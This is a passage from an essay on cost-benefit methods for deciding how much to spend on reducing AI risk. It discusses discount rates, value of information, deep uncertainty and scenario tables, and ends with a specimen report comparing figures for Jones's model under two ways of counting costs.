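The British government uses a discount rate of 3.5% a year, which Cordes breaks down into 1.5% for impatience and 2% for expected growth. Jones uses about 1%, and the difference can determine whether the recommended budget is zero. Suppose the baseline risk is 3%, every year of cost counts, and the other inputs stay at baseline. The first dollar returns $1.27 at Jones's rate, just under $1 at the British rate, and 71 cents at 7%, the 2003 circular's default according to Cordes. These figures follow Jones in discounting only the benefits. Discounting the costs too would bring the returns closer together,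 so the report should give both the rate and what it applies to.

Climate economists have calculated the value of information since at least 1993, according to Lemoine and Rudik. A report on AI spending could calculate it too. If the report recommends a budget that adjusts to new evidence, as newer climate models do, it should also state what the planner expects to learn and when she can revise the budget.

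Agencies may not follow written guidance. *Guidance Is Not Enough*, an article on the 2023 revision, names the barriers to implementing best practice as a major remaining concern.

### The case against more detail

More figures can make a guess look like a measurement. Cordes objected to the draft 2023 circular's discount rate of 1.7% because choosing a single value to one decimal place introduced "false precision". He preferred about 3%, with 2% as a low value and 4% or 5% as a high one. Discount rates are at least based on market interest rates, whereas some of Jones's ranges aren't based on any data. A value of information calculated from those ranges is therefore also a judgement. Jones told Gilson that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

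This objection is a good reason to round the figures, but not to report only the budget. The remaining risk and the first-dollar return use only the inputs already used for the budget. If those inputs are too weak to support these two figures, they are also too weak to support a recommendation to spend nothing.

Switching values require even less precision. Town B needs to know only whether its chance of success is above one in three, not whether it is exactly one in four. If its engineers' estimates ranged from 5% to 30%, the engineers could still agree not to build, because every estimate would be below one in three.

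The objection is more serious when nobody can defend any probabilities, which is called *deep uncertainty*. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls this a major blind spot of cost-benefit analysis and describes OMB's guidance on it since 2003 as vague. It adds that decision scientists have not agreed on how to handle uncertain catastrophes.

Scenario methods avoid probabilities by describing a few possible worlds and calculating what each budget would achieve in them. The next table does this for three worlds over a ten-year risky period.

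| World | Risk with no spending | Risk after spending 1% of GDP a year | Risk after spending 10% of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small risk (case A) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| Companies neglect precautions that work | 10% | 8.7% | 2.8% |
| Alignment is extremely hard (case C) | 10% | 10% | 9.95% |

In the second world, 90% of the risk is mitigable, and spending one year's GDP would remove 80% of the mitigable part. Spending 1% of GDP a year costs a tenth of a year's income in total. This barely lowers the risk in two of the worlds, but lowers it by 1.3 percentage points in the other, which is worth about 1.6 years of consumption at Jones's value of life.

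An analyst using robustness methods looks for a budget that does acceptably well in every world. The 1% budget is a plausible candidate, since its largest possible loss is small and its largest gain is about sixteen times its cost. The analyst still has to choose the worlds, and leaving out the second would make a zero budget look best in all the others. But it is easier to argue about whether companies neglect precautions that work than about whether the mitigable share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

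Rue and colleagues recommend using several models together, since each has its own assumptions, and note that the insight from a model can matter more than its numerical result. For Jones's model, that would mean reporting results under at least the two ways of counting costs.

### A specimen report for Jones's model

The sample table below compares both versions. The last column shows whether Jones's paper gives the figure for the published formula. Where it doesn't, the figure is an approximate calculation from his ranges. The paper gives none of the figures that include every year of cost.

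| Item | Published formula | Every year of cost counted | In the paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best spending at the baseline | 15.8% of GDP | Zero | Yes |
| Remaining risk at the baseline | 0.67% | 1% | Yes |
| First-dollar return at the baseline | 4.2 | 0.42 | Only an approximation, 3 |
| Average first-dollar return in the simulation | 6.1 | 0.5 | No |
| Median first-dollar return | 2.4 | 0.2 | No |
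| Return exceeded in one case in ten | 16 | 1.4 | No |
| Share of zeros | 33.1% | 85% | Yes |
| Average remaining risk in the zeros | 0.7% | 0.9% | No |
| Zeros that doubling the baseline risk would remove | One third | One sixth | No |
| Ranges of the inputs | Listed for all five | Same | Yes |
| Sources for the inputs | A survey for the baseline risk and official figures for the value of life | Same | None for mitigable share or effectiveness |
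| Correlations between the inputs | None assumed | Same | Not discussed |
| Average of the optima | 8.1% of GDP | 0.5% of GDP | Yes |
| Optimum under uncertainty | 10.6% of GDP | Zero | No |
| Value of learning every input | 6% of a year's consumption | 3% | No |
| Value of learning effectiveness alone | 1.4% of a year's consumption | 0.5% | No |
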